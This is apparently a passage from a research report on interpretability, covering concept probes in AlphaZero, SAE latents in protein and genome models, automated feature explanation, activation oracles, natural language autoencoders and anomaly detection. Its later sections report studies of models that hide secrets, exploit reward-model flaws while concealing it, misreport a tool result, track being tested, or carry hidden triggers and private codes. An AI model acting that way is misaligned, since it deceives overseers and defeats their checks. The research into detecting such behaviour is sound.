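*Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2022) used linear probes to look for human concepts in AlphaZero's network. A linear probe is a weighted sum of a layer's activations, with the weights trained to predict some property of the input. For example, the target might be 1 if the player to move has both bishops and 0 otherwise. The researchers defined 116 concepts themselves and took others from the formula that Stockfish 8, a conventional chess engine, uses to evaluate positions.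 They trained probes for every layer at many points in the network's training.

Many of the concepts became predictable after about 32,000 training steps. The probes usually did much worse on the raw input or on an untrained network, so the network had learned to compute something related to these concepts. This supports the hope that capable systems share features with people, even when they don't learn from human-written text. But AlphaZero and human players face the same rules, and it would be hard to play chess well without some notion of what each piece is worth.

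AlphaZero's match with human concepts didn't keep improving as it became stronger. Probes for Stockfish's measure of threats became more accurate and then less accurate, and Stockfish's measure of material became harder to predict from the later layers after 100,000 training steps. The 2019 curve would predict this for a system above human level. But Stockfish's formulas are only rough versions of the human concepts, and AlphaZero may have learned better versions.

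A mismatch between a probe and Stockfish can have an ordinary explanation. Among the positions where a probe's estimate was furthest from Stockfish's total score, 12 had estimates that were too favourable to White. In all 12, White could capture Black's queen during an exchange of pieces. McGrath and colleagues suggest that AlphaZero's network has to account for such captures in advance, whereas Stockfish's formula can leave them out because Stockfish's search handles them.

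Most concepts became no easier to predict after about the tenth of the network's 20 layers. The later layers may be choosing moves, or they may be computing features that weren't on the list. To investigate, the researchers used nonnegative matrix factorization, which splits activations into recurring parts and, like an SAE, needs no labels. Most of the parts from later layers "remain unexplained", but possibly only because nobody has studied them enough.

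McGrath and colleagues also found a limit to universality in chess. In the Ruy Lopez opening, many experts consider two of Black's replies equally good. Two of four training runs gave one reply a probability of 86–89%, while the remaining two gave the other reply 89–93%. As with the frequencies in the arithmetic networks, chance seems to determine which solution a network learns when the options are about equally good.

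### Searching for concepts absent from human games

A probe can only find a concept that somebody has already defined. Schut and colleagues therefore started from AlphaZero's plans and looked for directions in its activation space that could explain why its search selected one sequence of moves over another.

For a given position, let z⁺_t be the activation after t moves of the chosen sequence, and z⁻_t the activation after t moves of a worse one. The method finds the vector v that solves

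minimize ‖v‖₁ such that v·z⁺_t ≥ v·z⁻_t for every t

Here ‖v‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of v's entries, and keeping it small pushes most of them to zero. In practice, the difference has to exceed a minimum, because otherwise a vector of zeros would satisfy every condition. If the plan works by preventing something, the inequality reverses.

Suppose each activation vector has three entries. The vectors are (3, 2, 1) and then (4, 1, 3) along the chosen sequence, and (1, 1, 2) and then (2, 2, 3) along the worse one. Only the first entry is higher both times, so the method puts all of v's weight there. The real layers have 16,384 entries, so many vectors can satisfy a few such conditions by chance. To reduce these chance matches, Schut and colleagues added conditions that compare the chosen sequence with worse ones that branch off from it later.

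They focused on plans that AlphaZero had learned late. They took two versions of the network 75 Elo points apart (enough for the stronger one to score about 61% against the weaker) and kept the positions where the two disagreed on the best move. They then filtered the resulting vectors in two ways.

The first filter tested whether another network could learn the concept from examples. For each vector, the researchers collected prototypes, positions where AlphaZero's plan satisfies the same conditions. The student was an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the final version in fewer than 20% of these positions. The researchers trained it on some of the prototypes and tested it on the rest. Students trained on prototypes improved much more than students trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games, so the benefit did not come only from studying a stronger player's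 moves.

The second filter was for novelty. The researchers passed positions from human games and from AlphaZero's games through the network and found the main directions of each set of activations. They then tried to rebuild v from the first k directions of each set:

novelty = error using human games − error using AlphaZero's games

They kept v only if this value was positive for every k they tried. The first filter had removed 97.6% of the candidates, and this one removed 27.1% of the rest, leaving fewer than 2% of the original vectors.

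The novelty score measures what people know only indirectly, because it depends on which positions they reach in their games. A grandmaster may understand an idea but rarely get the chance to use it, or may avoid it because it is too risky against a human opponent. AlphaZero's games and the human games were also not very different. In the layer where they differed most, activations from the human games spanned 7,857 dimensions and those from AlphaZero's games 8,269, about 5% more.

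### Teaching the concepts to grandmasters

Schut and colleagues tested the surviving concepts on four grandmasters, all current or former world champions. Each player received a different set of three or four concepts, with four puzzles per concept in each of three phases. The players first solved puzzles without help, then studied AlphaZero's continuations for the same puzzles, and finally solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. The researchers never named or described the concepts, and they assigned puzzles to the first and third phases at random.

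| Grandmaster | Solved before teaching | Solved after teaching |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together, the players went from solving 13 of 52 puzzles (25%) to solving 24 of 51 (47%). They improved on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on 3 and got worse on 2.

The paper reports an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12. That would make chance a very unlikely explanation, but the standard error seems too small. Scores changed by whole puzzles, with 8 gains, 3 ties and 2 losses, so it can't be much below 0.3. The average gain would then be at most about 2.7 standard errors, which is still suggestive. A cruder test that ignores the size of the changes gives weaker evidence, because a split at least as uneven as 8 to 2 would occur by chance about 11% of the time.

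A bigger problem is that the main text reports no control for the grandmasters like the one for the AI students. The study could have had some grandmasters train on random positions from AlphaZero's games, or tested them on concepts they had not studied. Without such a control, we can't tell whether the players learned particular concepts or just learned to expect strange moves. Schut and colleagues acknowledge the second possibility but think it less likely with players who routinely look for unusual ideas. A puzzle also counted as solved only if the player chose AlphaZero's move, so the scores measure agreement with AlphaZero, and some moves marked wrong may have been nearly as good.

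Two of the puzzles show how hard it can be to put such a concept into words. In one, the grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first used the bishop to provoke a pawn move that weakened Black's king, then retreated it to the same square. The weakness later let White give up the queen for a knight and a bishop. In the other, a quiet queen move prepared the sacrifice of a pawn in front of White's own king.

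Both plans satisfy the conditions for the same vector. Schut and colleagues describe the concept as using tactics against an opponent's weaknesses to achieve strategic and preventive aims, but concede that it may not be clear exactly what the two puzzles have in common. They also relate the concept to known ones, such as controlling space, by building a graph of how the vectors are connected. The grandmaster who studied this concept solved none of its four puzzles beforehand and two of them afterwards.

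Nobody has stated precisely what makes a concept like this active, so it isn't readable in the sense used in this report, but a player may still have learned to use it from a handful of examples. This is useful for playing better chess but less useful for checking a model, because a player who has only a feel for a concept can't easily say when the model will apply it.

### Latents in protein and genome models

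In biology, researchers can compare a model's features with large databases of what people already know. In *InterPLM*, Simon and Zou (2024) studied the smallest version of ESM-2, a language model for proteins that treats amino acids as tokens. They trained an SAE with 10,240 latents on each of the model's six layers, which have 320 neurons each, and compared the latents with 433 concepts from Swiss-Prot, a database of proteins that experts have annotated.

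A latent matched a concept if its F1 score was above 0.5 on two separate sets of proteins. The score combines precision P, the share of the latent's activity that falls on the concept, and recall R, the share of the concept that the latent finds:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

Many annotations cover long stretches of a protein, while a latent may be active at only one or two important positions in them. One latent was active at just two positions in each of the 45 tyrosine recombinases in the test set. Its precision was perfect, but it covered only 1.1% of the annotated amino acids, which would give an F1 of about 0.02. Simon and Zou therefore counted a stretch as found if the latent was active anywhere in it, which raised its F1 to 1.

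By this measure, up to 2,548 latents in a layer matched a known concept, compared with at most 46 neurons. The gap is smaller as a share of the total, at about 25% of latents and 14% of neurons. The difference is clearer in the range of concepts, with up to 143 covered by latents and only 15 by neurons. In a control with shuffled weights, no latents matched a biological concept, although hundreds tracked individual amino acids, much like the single-token latents in random language models.

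Simon and Zou also tested whether some latents affect the model's predictions. Collagen-like proteins have the amino acid glycine at every third position. When the researchers increased latents for this pattern at a single glycine, the model gave glycine a higher probability three positions later too. Latents for glycine in general affected only the position where the researchers increased them.

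Across the layers, fewer than 20% of latents had a Swiss-Prot label. Biologists may already know what some of the others represent, because databases are incomplete. *MotifAE Reveals Functional Sequence Patterns from Protein Language Model* notes that one collection of short protein motifs had only about 350 entries in 2025. One unlabelled latent in ESM-2 responded to a hexapeptide beta helix, a structure biologists had already named but Swiss-Prot did not annotate. Other unlabelled latents may reflect SAE errors, or similarities that proteins have only because they share an ancestor.

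Work on Evo 2, a model trained on DNA from all domains of life, has so far concentrated on known biology. *Genome modelling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* reports features for the boundaries between coding and non-coding segments of genes, for sites where regulatory proteins bind, and for viral DNA embedded in bacterial genomes. *Interpreting Genomic Language Models using Sparse Autoencoders* found that SAE latents from Evo 2 were more interpretable than its raw activations in 42 of 55 tests based on genomic concepts.

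According to the blog post *contrastive feature search*, the Evo 2 researchers started with a known concept and looked for latents that matched it. This is an efficient way to find familiar features, but it can't show how many latents match no known concept. Arc Institute's *Evo Mechanistic Interpretability Visualizer* also displays latents that correspond to known concepts, ranked by how well they identify those concepts. The published examples therefore make the model look more readable than a random sample of its latents might.

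### From a latent to a discovery

The discoveries that Simon and Zou confirmed came from latents they could already interpret. One latent tracked the Nudix box, a known protein motif, and was strongly active on a protein that had no Nudix label in Swiss-Prot. Another database, InterPro, lists the motif in that protein. A latent for a family of protein-cutting enzymes revealed a missing label in the same way. These discoveries are useful, but they corrected one database with information that another already had.

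Simon and Zou made a more ambitious prediction from a latent without a Swiss-Prot label. It was active on enzymes that attach sugars to other molecules. Most of these enzymes had no annotated binding sites, but in one that did, the sites were next to the positions where the latent was active. Simon and Zou used this pattern to propose binding sites in the unannotated enzymes, but said these still needed validation.

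*Mechanistic interpretability of fine-tuned protein language models for nanobody thermostability prediction* reports a similar result for antibody fragments. The latents identified amino acids known to make the fragments more stable in heat, along with others that nobody had characterized. The uncharacterized ones are candidates for laboratory tests, but interpreting the latents still depended heavily on manual work by experts.

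More recent work tries to extract something usable from a model's internals. *Discovery of a Hematopoietic Manifold in scGPT* (2026) examines a model of gene activity in single cells and extracts an algorithm related to blood cell formation. The paper claims to be the first to use mechanistic interpretability to extract a competitive algorithm from a foundation model (a large model trained for general use). If the claim holds up, the model's internal knowledge is good enough to reuse. But an algorithm can perform well on a known process without revealing anything new about it.

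In *Glyph*, Holland, Kumar and colleagues (2026) apply SAEs to models of clinical data, interpret the latents as coded clinical concepts, and assess their value for discovery. This method could reveal that a familiar finding predicts a disease nobody had linked it to. It seems less suited to finding a concept that medicine has no code for, because it builds its interpretations from existing codes.

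Even a correct interpretation describes the model and may not be true of the world. For example, a latent could track a quirk of how a laboratory collected its samples. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) therefore proposes treating a mechanism found in a model as a hypothesis and testing it with new data or experiments, without the model where possible. *Toward Knowledge-Centric AI* (2026) finds "no validated route" for turning what models of structured data capture into reliable explicit knowledge. *From Observation to Insight* (2026) says that attempts to make discoveries from model internals have had "mixed successes".

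Biology still offers better checks than most fields. The forum post *sparse autoencoders for single cell models* argues that researchers can compare latents with decades of experiments and databases of known pathways, which have no equivalent for most features of a language model. But if a feature is new, the databases can only show that it isn't in them, and somebody has to run an experiment to test it.

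### Which kinds of unreadable feature the evidence covers

The evidence is strongest for features that are unlabelled because nobody has looked closely. Labelling the hexapeptide latent only required someone to recognize a known structure. Many of the unlabelled protein latents, and some of the unexplained parts of AlphaZero, may be explained the same way.

Some evidence suggests that people can grasp features they have no word for. The chess concepts are the best example, because the grandmasters improved without being given a name or description for them. Schut and colleagues point out that any description in ordinary language will make a new concept sound like existing ones, and that a new concept may need a new term. However, the study had no control, so it is unclear how much the players learned about each concept.

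None of these studies shows that a feature has no short description, but such features are possible. Five yes-or-no facts about a chess position have 32 combinations, and a feature could be active on any subset of them, which gives 2³², or about 4.3 billion, possible features. A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows only 100 million two-word phrases, enough to describe about 2% of them. But networks don't learn features at random, and training probably favours ones with some regularity, so we can't use this calculation to estimate how many of a real network's features lack a short description.

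The length of a description also depends on the vocabulary available. Chess players say "fork" when one piece attacks two others at once, but a beginner needs the whole explanation. A feature that takes a page to describe today might take a sentence once people have the right terms. Researchers could test a difficult feature by writing longer and longer descriptions and measuring how well each predicts the feature's activity on new inputs. If each added sentence covers only a few more cases, the description is becoming a list of cases, which would suggest that no short description exists, though someone might still find one later.

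The chess study was also unlikely to find such a feature, because it selected concepts that a student could learn from a few examples. A concept with hundreds of exceptions would probably have failed that filter, so the grandmasters would never have seen it. Their success shows at most that some of AlphaZero's unfamiliar concepts are learnable, but not what share.

We also can't assume that the discarded 97.6% of vectors are unlearnable. Schut and colleagues attribute the losses to the requirement that the student begin with less than 20% agreement, so many of the discarded vectors may represent things that earlier versions of AlphaZero had already learned. Others may be noise or apply to a single position. The filter also used a network as the student, and a network might easily learn from examples that would mean nothing to a person.

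A better test would be to sample the discarded vectors and remove each one's direction from AlphaZero's activations. If AlphaZero then played worse in the relevant positions, the vector would represent something the network uses. Grandmasters could try to learn the concepts these vectors represent alongside the ones that passed the filter, with random positions as a control. The concepts that AlphaZero uses but no grandmaster could learn would be the best candidates for features beyond human understanding.

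## Automated explanation of features

Nobody can study every latent in a large dictionary as closely as Chen studied the ASCII latent, so researchers have language models write the descriptions and test them. This approach is also the most concrete version so far of the amplified overseer that Hubinger had in mind. It saves a great deal of labour, but all the methods produce descriptions in human language, so it is unclear whether they can describe a feature for which people have no concept.

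### Explain, predict and score

The basic loop has four steps:

1. Researchers collect passages that activate a latent and mark how active it is on each token.
2. A language model, the explainer, reads the passages and writes a short description of what they have in common.
3. A language model acting as the predictor gets the description and some new passages. It predicts the latent's activity on each token without seeing the real values.
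4. The researchers score the description by how well the predicted activity correlates with the real activity.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) traces the procedure to Bills and colleagues at OpenAI, who automated it in 2023 for GPT-2's neurons.

Suppose a latent responds to the Latin names of plants, and an explainer has offered two descriptions of it. The numbers below are invented.

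| Word | Real activity | Predicted from "Latin words" | Predicted from "Latin names of plants" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quercus | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Salix | 6 | 8 | 8 |
| habeas | 0 | 8 | 0 |
| veritas | 0 | 8 | 0 |
| table | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| river | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The first description has a correlation of 0.49 with the real activity, and the second has 0.99. But if the sample had two English words in place of "habeas" and "veritas", both would score 0.99. Latin is rare in ordinary text, so a random sample would often fail to distinguish them.

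Bricken and colleagues applied the loop to their one-layer network in 2023, with Claude as both explainer and predictor. Claude made 540 predictions for each latent, one for every token in 60 nine-token passages. Half of the passages came from across the latent's range of activity, because a polysemantic neuron can seem to have a single meaning in the passages that activate it most. Claude's predictions were clearly better for latents than for neurons.

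They also tested whether the descriptions predicted the latents' effects. Claude read a description and a list of tokens, half of them tokens that the latent makes much more likely and half chosen at random, and judged which ones the latent promotes. It was right 74% of the time for latents and 58% for neurons, where guessing would give 50%. This is a useful check because the explainer had seen only the text that activated the latent, not the tokens it promotes.

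A human annotator who didn't know which examples came from latents and which from neurons also found latents easier to interpret. The median neuron scored 0, meaning that he couldn't form any hypothesis about it, while the median latent scored 12, well above the 8 that the team considered quite interpretable. However, these comparisons excluded dead latents and the 292 rarest ones, which made up about 7% of the dictionary. People found the rarest latents hardest to understand, so the averages describe the more readable part of the dictionary.

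### Cheaper scores and harder tests

Bricken and colleagues estimated that predicting the activity of 100,000 latents on every token of a single 4,096-token passage would cost $12,500 to $25,000 at the prices of the time.

In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) proposed less compute-intensive ways to score descriptions of latents. In detection scoring, a language model uses the description to judge whether a whole passage activates the latent. In fuzzing, it judges whether the highlighted tokens are the ones that activate the latent. Heap and colleagues applied the fuzzing test to random networks. Ognev and colleagues scored descriptions in several models at once and found that a minority carried over between models through their shared dictionary.

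*FADE* (2025) separates four things that a single score can mix together:

- Clarity: whether new text written from the description activates the latent.
- Responsiveness: whether existing text that fits the description activates it.
- Purity: whether text that doesn't fit leaves it inactive.
- Faithfulness: whether turning the latent up brings the described concept into the model's output.

The description "Latin words" would score well on purity, since everything that activates the plant latent is Latin. It would score badly on clarity, because most Latin sentences would not activate the latent. Someone who saw both scores would know that the description was too broad rather than simply wrong.

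In the 2024 interview with Patel, Bricken suggested having a model edit the input text, predict whether the latent will become active, and search for what makes the difference. A network always computes the same activations from the same text, so any change in the latent's activation must come from the edit. For the plant latent, replacing "Quercus" with "veritas" would rule out the broad description.

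This is a much harder test than prediction on a fixed sample, and it doesn't need a person to choose the examples. But an agent will only test the edits it generates. An agent studying the ASCII latent, for instance, might never connect Base64 with readable text. It might change hundreds of characters at random and learn only that some strings activate the latent and others don't.

### Descriptions that miss the finer rule

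"Base64 text" would score fairly well as a description of the ASCII latent. Suppose that 8 of every 10 Base64 tokens in a sample come from encoded ASCII, and that the latent is on for those and off for everything else. If Base64 is rare, the description has a correlation of about 0.89 with the latent, even though it omits the requirement that the text encode ASCII. Bills and colleagues made a related point, which Šekrst and Geld repeat, that a good score doesn't show whether a description captures what a neuron does or only something that tends to accompany it. A description of the second kind may fail when the data change.

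Automated explanation gets harder as the subject model becomes more capable. Bills and colleagues could use an explainer far stronger than their subject, GPT-2, but researchers who study the strongest available model have no stronger explainer. If the subject has a concept that the explainer lacks, the explainer will probably describe the nearest concept it knows. The predictor also needs the concept, or it will make poor predictions even from a correct description.

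A low score is therefore ambiguous. The latent may represent something unfamiliar, it may be an artefact of SAE training, or the explainer may have missed a rule that another model would notice. Low scores are useful mainly for finding latents to examine more closely.

A model explaining a feature can sometimes notice what a person would miss. Bricken told Patel about a latent that a person had labelled as active on Latin words. A model described it more precisely, as active on Latin words that define plants. This is an anecdote, but it is believable because a language model knows more botanical Latin than most people do. The better label still uses familiar concepts, though, and anyone can understand it immediately.

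### Asking questions about activations

The loop above describes one latent at a time and needs an SAE to isolate it first. Another approach skips the SAE and gives a language model the activation itself. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained models to answer questions about another model's activations, such as whether a text is positive in tone or what goal an assistant is pursuing. The oracle starts as a copy of the target model, so it isn't weaker than the target.

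The question includes placeholder tokens. At an early layer, the researchers add the target's activation v to the placeholder's own activation h, after rescaling v to the same length:

h′ = h + ‖h‖ × v/‖v‖

If h has length 10 and v has length 50, the oracle receives h + v/5, which rescales v to the length of h. This lets the oracle accept activations from different layers, and even the difference between two models' activations.

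The training set had about a million examples of three kinds, all with known answers. The oracle answered questions about an assistant's instructions, answered yes-or-no questions about a text, and predicted the words just before or after the tokens whose activations it received.

The next test of the oracles used models that other researchers had trained to keep secrets. One group of models hinted at a word without saying it. An oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method based on model internals. Another group followed instructions written in Base64 without revealing them. The oracle succeeded 59% of the time on this group, compared with 52% for the best earlier internals-based method. This fits the guess that a model able to decode Base64 represents the content of the string and not only its format. Methods that relied only on prompting the model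 remained competitive, but the oracles matched or beat them on two of the three kinds of secret.

An oracle might do well just by recovering the input text, which a researcher could read anyway. To rule this out, Karvonen and colleagues trained models on facts about 100 fictional people, then gave the oracle activations from a prompt containing only a person's name. For three open models, accuracy rose from about 5% without oracle training to about 14% with it. Claude Haiku 3.5 reached 35%, but the amount of oracle training made no clear difference for that model. The open models themselves could answer over 80% of such questions, so the oracles recovered only a small part of what the models had learned. Some of that information may not have been in the activations.

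Karvonen and colleagues also did not train the oracles to express uncertainty, and the oracles often guess when they have little information. The question itself can suggest a plausible answer. Researchers at Anthropic, the developer of Claude, later trained their own oracles and found that simple changes in wording moved the scores by up to 10 percentage points.

Oracles are further limited in explaining unfamiliar features, because somebody has to think of the right question and all the training answers concern things that people already know how to describe. An oracle might generalise beyond those answers, but its training does not reward it for doing so.

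### Natural language autoencoders

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) needs neither questions nor known answers. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, built it from two modified copies of the target model. The verbalizer receives an activation and writes a description of up to about 500 tokens. The reconstructor sees only the description and tries to compute the original activation from it. Both parts train to reduce

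loss = average of ‖h − R(z)‖²

where h is the activation, z is the verbalizer's description of it, and R(z) is the reconstruction. This is the squared error from an SAE's loss, with a piece of text taking the place of the active latents.

At each training step, the verbalizer writes several descriptions of each activation, and the reconstructor rebuilds the activation from each description. Ordinary regression then adjusts the reconstructor to reduce its errors. The verbalizer samples its words randomly, so the researchers can't pass the error back through it in the same way. They instead train it with reinforcement learning, which makes the descriptions that led to good reconstructions more likely.

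This loss doesn't require the descriptions to be readable, and in some early runs they turned into gibberish while the reconstructions improved. The researchers therefore first trained both parts on summaries by Claude Opus 4.5, which read passages of text and summarized what a language model would need to predict the next words. During the joint training that followed, a penalty kept the verbalizer from drifting too far from the style of these summaries.

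The reconstructions explained 30–40% of the variance in the activations after the warm start and 60–80% after joint training. The descriptions also became more informative, for instance about a user's occupation when the text only implied it.

These safeguards matter for unfamiliar features because they tie the verbalizer to descriptions that Claude wrote from the text alone, in terms that people use. If a model had a concept with no ordinary name, gibberish might convey it to the reconstructor better than English, but the penalty would discourage the verbalizer from using gibberish. The verbalizer could also omit a rare feature with little effect on the score. If the feature accounts for 0.1% of the variance, omitting it lowers explained variance by at most 0.001.

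### What the audits found

Anthropic used NLAs to examine Claude Opus 4.6 before release. Early versions of the model sometimes answered English questions in another language, such as Russian. The NLA's descriptions kept mentioning the user's supposed native language long before the model switched to it. This led the researchers to search for and find training examples that paired a translated question with an answer still in the original language.

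In another test, researchers rigged a tool to return 492 for a calculation whose correct answer was 491. Opus 4.6 had to report the tool's result, but it reported 491 and didn't mention the conflict. The NLA's descriptions suggested that the model had worked out 491 beforehand and relied on that answer. A separate analysis using SAE latents supported this account.

References to being tested also appeared more often in the descriptions than in the model's own output. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports them in 16% of cases in a test of destructive coding, where the model never mentioned being tested, and on 26% of problems in a well-known coding benchmark. The rate in ordinary conversations was below 1%. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues made the test prompts more realistic, the rate usually fell.

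Šekrst and Geld accept that some internal state tracks the difference between tests and real use, but not that it must be a belief about being tested. A representation of how artificial a prompt sounds would vary in much the same way. The distinction may not matter to someone comparing two tests, but it matters a good deal to anyone who wants to know what the model would do if an artificial-sounding prompt were real.

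The hardest trial was an auditing game. Researchers had trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 on an invented study of flaws in reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training. This version had also learned to exploit these flaws and hide that it was doing so. An automated auditor won if it discovered this motive. When the auditor had no access to the training data, it won 12–15% of the time with an NLA and less than 3% of the time without one.

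The NLA's own training text didn't include the invented study. However, its verbalizer started as a copy of the misaligned model, so its explanations could have come from what that model had already learned rather than from the activation. This doesn't seem to be the full explanation, because an NLA trained on a layer just before the middle of the model often mentioned reward models, while NLAs trained on a later layer did not. If the verbalizer were only repeating what it had learned, the choice of layer should not have mattered.

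### Text that reconstructs but misleads

NLA descriptions contain many false details. The descriptions for one passage about Korean history, for example, named a source that the passage didn't mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about the general theme were more reliable than claims about details, and that a claim was more likely to be true if it recurred in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens. Anthropic therefore reads the descriptions for themes and tries to confirm any finding by another method.

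*Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) checked four NLAs that Anthropic had released for open models. Between 76% and 93% of the claims in their descriptions contradicted the source text or had no support in it. The descriptions were still informative, because a language model that saw only the description could pick the true continuation of the text from ten options at least 96% of the time.

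These figures probably overstate how much is false, because a check against the source text alone would count a correct reading of the model's plan as unsupported. For example, when Opus 4.6 wrote a rhyming couplet, the NLA's descriptions mentioned "rabbit", which the model was planning to use, before the word had appeared. Invented names and quotations can't be explained this way.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed about the same during training. One might have expected it to fall, since deleting a true claim from a description damages the reconstruction more than deleting a false one. When Lek and colleagues trained NLAs on three open models, unsupported claims and writing faults increased as reconstruction improved. The correlation was close, but any two quantities that rise during training will be correlated, so this doesn't show that one causes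 the other.

The reward is also blind to some true information. For two vectors of length one,

‖h − u‖² = 2 − 2(h · u)

Suppose an activation h is equally likely to point north, south, east or west. The description "east or west" rules out half of the possibilities. But east and west average to zero, so every guess u still has an expected error of 2, the same as with no description. Lek and colleagues' alternative, Flow-NLA, also gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation and trains it to remove the noise using the description. Ruling out north and south then helps the reconstructor. In their experiments, Flow-NLA kept much of the gain in useful information while limiting the growth in unsupported claims.

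*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026) tested individual claims in an NLA's descriptions by replacing one at a time with a false alternative and rebuilding the activation. For one released NLA, the replacement made a detectable difference for only about 2% of 1,517 specific claims. This is a lower bound, because the test also missed most cases of a topic known to be in the activation. Reconstruction still worked when the whole description was paraphrased, but it got much worse when the content words were masked. The reconstruction score therefore seems to depend mostly on the gist of the description.

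A false word can also carry real information. In small artificial settings where Dingeto knew exactly what each activation contained, all five standard training runs produced private codes. For example, a verbalizer might write "mirror" whenever the text mentions a lamp, and its reconstructor would learn to treat "mirror" as "lamp", so the reconstruction would be good even though the description was wrong. When Dingeto replaced the reconstructor with one trained separately, the reconstruction largely stopped depending on such words but still depended on true claims.

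Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found little evidence of hidden codes in their NLAs, because translating the descriptions into French or paraphrasing them caused only small losses. Those tests can detect a code in the style or word order but seem much less likely to detect one in the meaning, since the French translation of "mirror" still means mirror. An independently trained reconstructor would be a better check.

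Even without codes, a description can identify an activation and still be wrong about what it does. Šekrst and Geld imagine a description with two parts: the state is active on words like "sorry", and it is the model deciding to soften bad news. The reconstructor may need only the first part, so the second, which is the part a reader cares about, could be wrong with little or no effect on the score.

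The best evidence against this worry comes from edited descriptions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the description of the couplet, along with related words. They rebuilt activations from both versions and added the difference to the model's activation. The model changed its rhyme accordingly about half the time. In another test, Opus 4.6 was asked for an odd number but usually gave an even one, because its instructions implied a reward for even numbers. When the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the same way, the model gave odd numbers more often.

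So the descriptions have some connection to states that affect behaviour. Šekrst and Geld reply that the added vector may work like a new instruction in the prompt, whatever the original state was. Their objection seems right about the label, but the experiments still tested a prediction that the reconstruction score could not. Such experiments are harder for an unfamiliar feature, because somebody has to know which edit to make and what change in behaviour to expect.

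### New words for unfamiliar concepts

Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) argue in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* that people and models need new words for concepts they don't yet share. As a demonstration, they added new words to a language model's vocabulary and trained only the numbers that represent those words. One new word let them control the length of the model's answers, and another made the answers more varied.

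Researchers could also teach people a new word for an unfamiliar feature. They might attach the word to a latent and show people examples with and without the feature until they learn when it applies, much as the grandmasters learned AlphaZero's concepts without a definition. People could then use the word in reasoning, arguments and later descriptions. The demonstration doesn't test this, because length and variety are concepts that people already have.

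A new word doesn't guarantee that anyone understands it. A sensible test would be to have a person take the predictor's place, study some examples, and then predict the latent's activity on new texts, including near misses that an agent had produced by editing. Success would show that people can learn the concept even if they can't define it. If studying the examples didn't improve the person's predictions, the word would be no more informative than a label like "latent 2,417".

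New words also can't help with information that the describing model is unable to express. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give the example of a model with a hidden trigger, a phrase that sets off unwanted behaviour. The model may be unable to describe the trigger even though other methods can detect it in the activations.

Dingeto instead trains the target model so that chosen content remains easy to extract from its activations. In a test on Pythia-160M, a simple classifier trained on the activations then ranked the verbalizer's true claims above its false ones 96% of the time, up from 82%. But the researcher has to choose the content in advance, which is impossible for a concept that nobody has.

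The part of a model that can't be put into words could be large. In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues found that a model can report on a small set of its representations, while a much larger share of its processing is automatic. If this holds widely, oracles and NLAs may work best on the part of a model that is already easy to put into words. Better descriptions of that part would still be valuable for audits, because it may well contain plans and hidden motives, but they would be little help in estimating how many unfamiliar features the rest contains.

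## Anomaly detection for features nobody can explain

People may be able to tell that a feature is active for the first time even if they can't say what it means. Bricken suggested to Patel an alarm based on this, which would treat a strange latent's first activation as "a red flag", whatever the latent represents. An SAE learns its latents without labels, so nobody has to decide in advance what to look for.

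Anomaly detection is much less demanding for people than explaining a feature. It requires only a record of what is normal, but a good record is hard to make.

### From a first activation to an alarm

Bricken didn't describe a procedure, but a working system would need roughly five steps:

1. Collect reference text on which people trust the model's behaviour.
2. Run the model on this text and record its normal internal activity.
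3. Score each new input by how far the model's activity departs from the record.
4. Choose a threshold, and raise an alarm when a score exceeds it.
5. Have a person or another system review the alarm and decide what to do.

*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose, 2025) uses the score closest to Bricken's idea, which is the number of latents that are active on a new input but were never active on the trusted data. If a new prompt activates 40 latents and 38 of them were also active on the trusted data, its score is 2.

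A more common score, the Mahalanobis distance, doesn't need an SAE:

distance = √((x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ))

Here x is the new activation, μ is the average activation on the reference text, and Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how much each entry varies and which entries vary together. Suppose activations have two entries, each with an average of 0 and a variance of 1, and the correlation between them is 0.8. The activations (2, 2) and (2, −2) are at the same straight-line distance from the average. But the entries usually rise and fall together, so (2, 2) has a Mahalanobis distance of 2.1, while (2, −2) has one of 6.3.

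### How many alarms would be false

A harmless latent may be missing from the record only because it is rare. A latent that is active on a share p of tokens has a probability of about e^(−pN) of being absent from N reference tokens. Suppose a dictionary has 100,000 harmless latents, each active on one token in a billion, and the reference text is a billion tokens long. Then pN is 1, and about 37% of these latents, or 37,000, never appear in the record. About 23,000 of them become active for the first time over the next billion tokens, which is one false alarm for every 43,000 tokens. Reviewing them at five minutes each would take about 1,900 hours, or roughly a year of one person's work.

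These figures are illustrative, and they assume that a latent's activity on one token is independent of its activity on others. In real latents, activity tends to cluster, so a latent for an obscure disease might be active ten times in one article and then stay off for a long time. If all activity came in bursts of ten, about 90,000 latents would be missing from the record, but only about 8,600 of them would appear in the next billion tokens.

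The result depends on the product pN, so latents active on one token in a million would cause just as many false alarms with a million tokens of reference text. Numbers like these are more realistic, because somebody has to check the trusted text, and an SAE can hardly learn a latent that is active only a few times in training. The 23,000 alarms would then occur within a million tokens.

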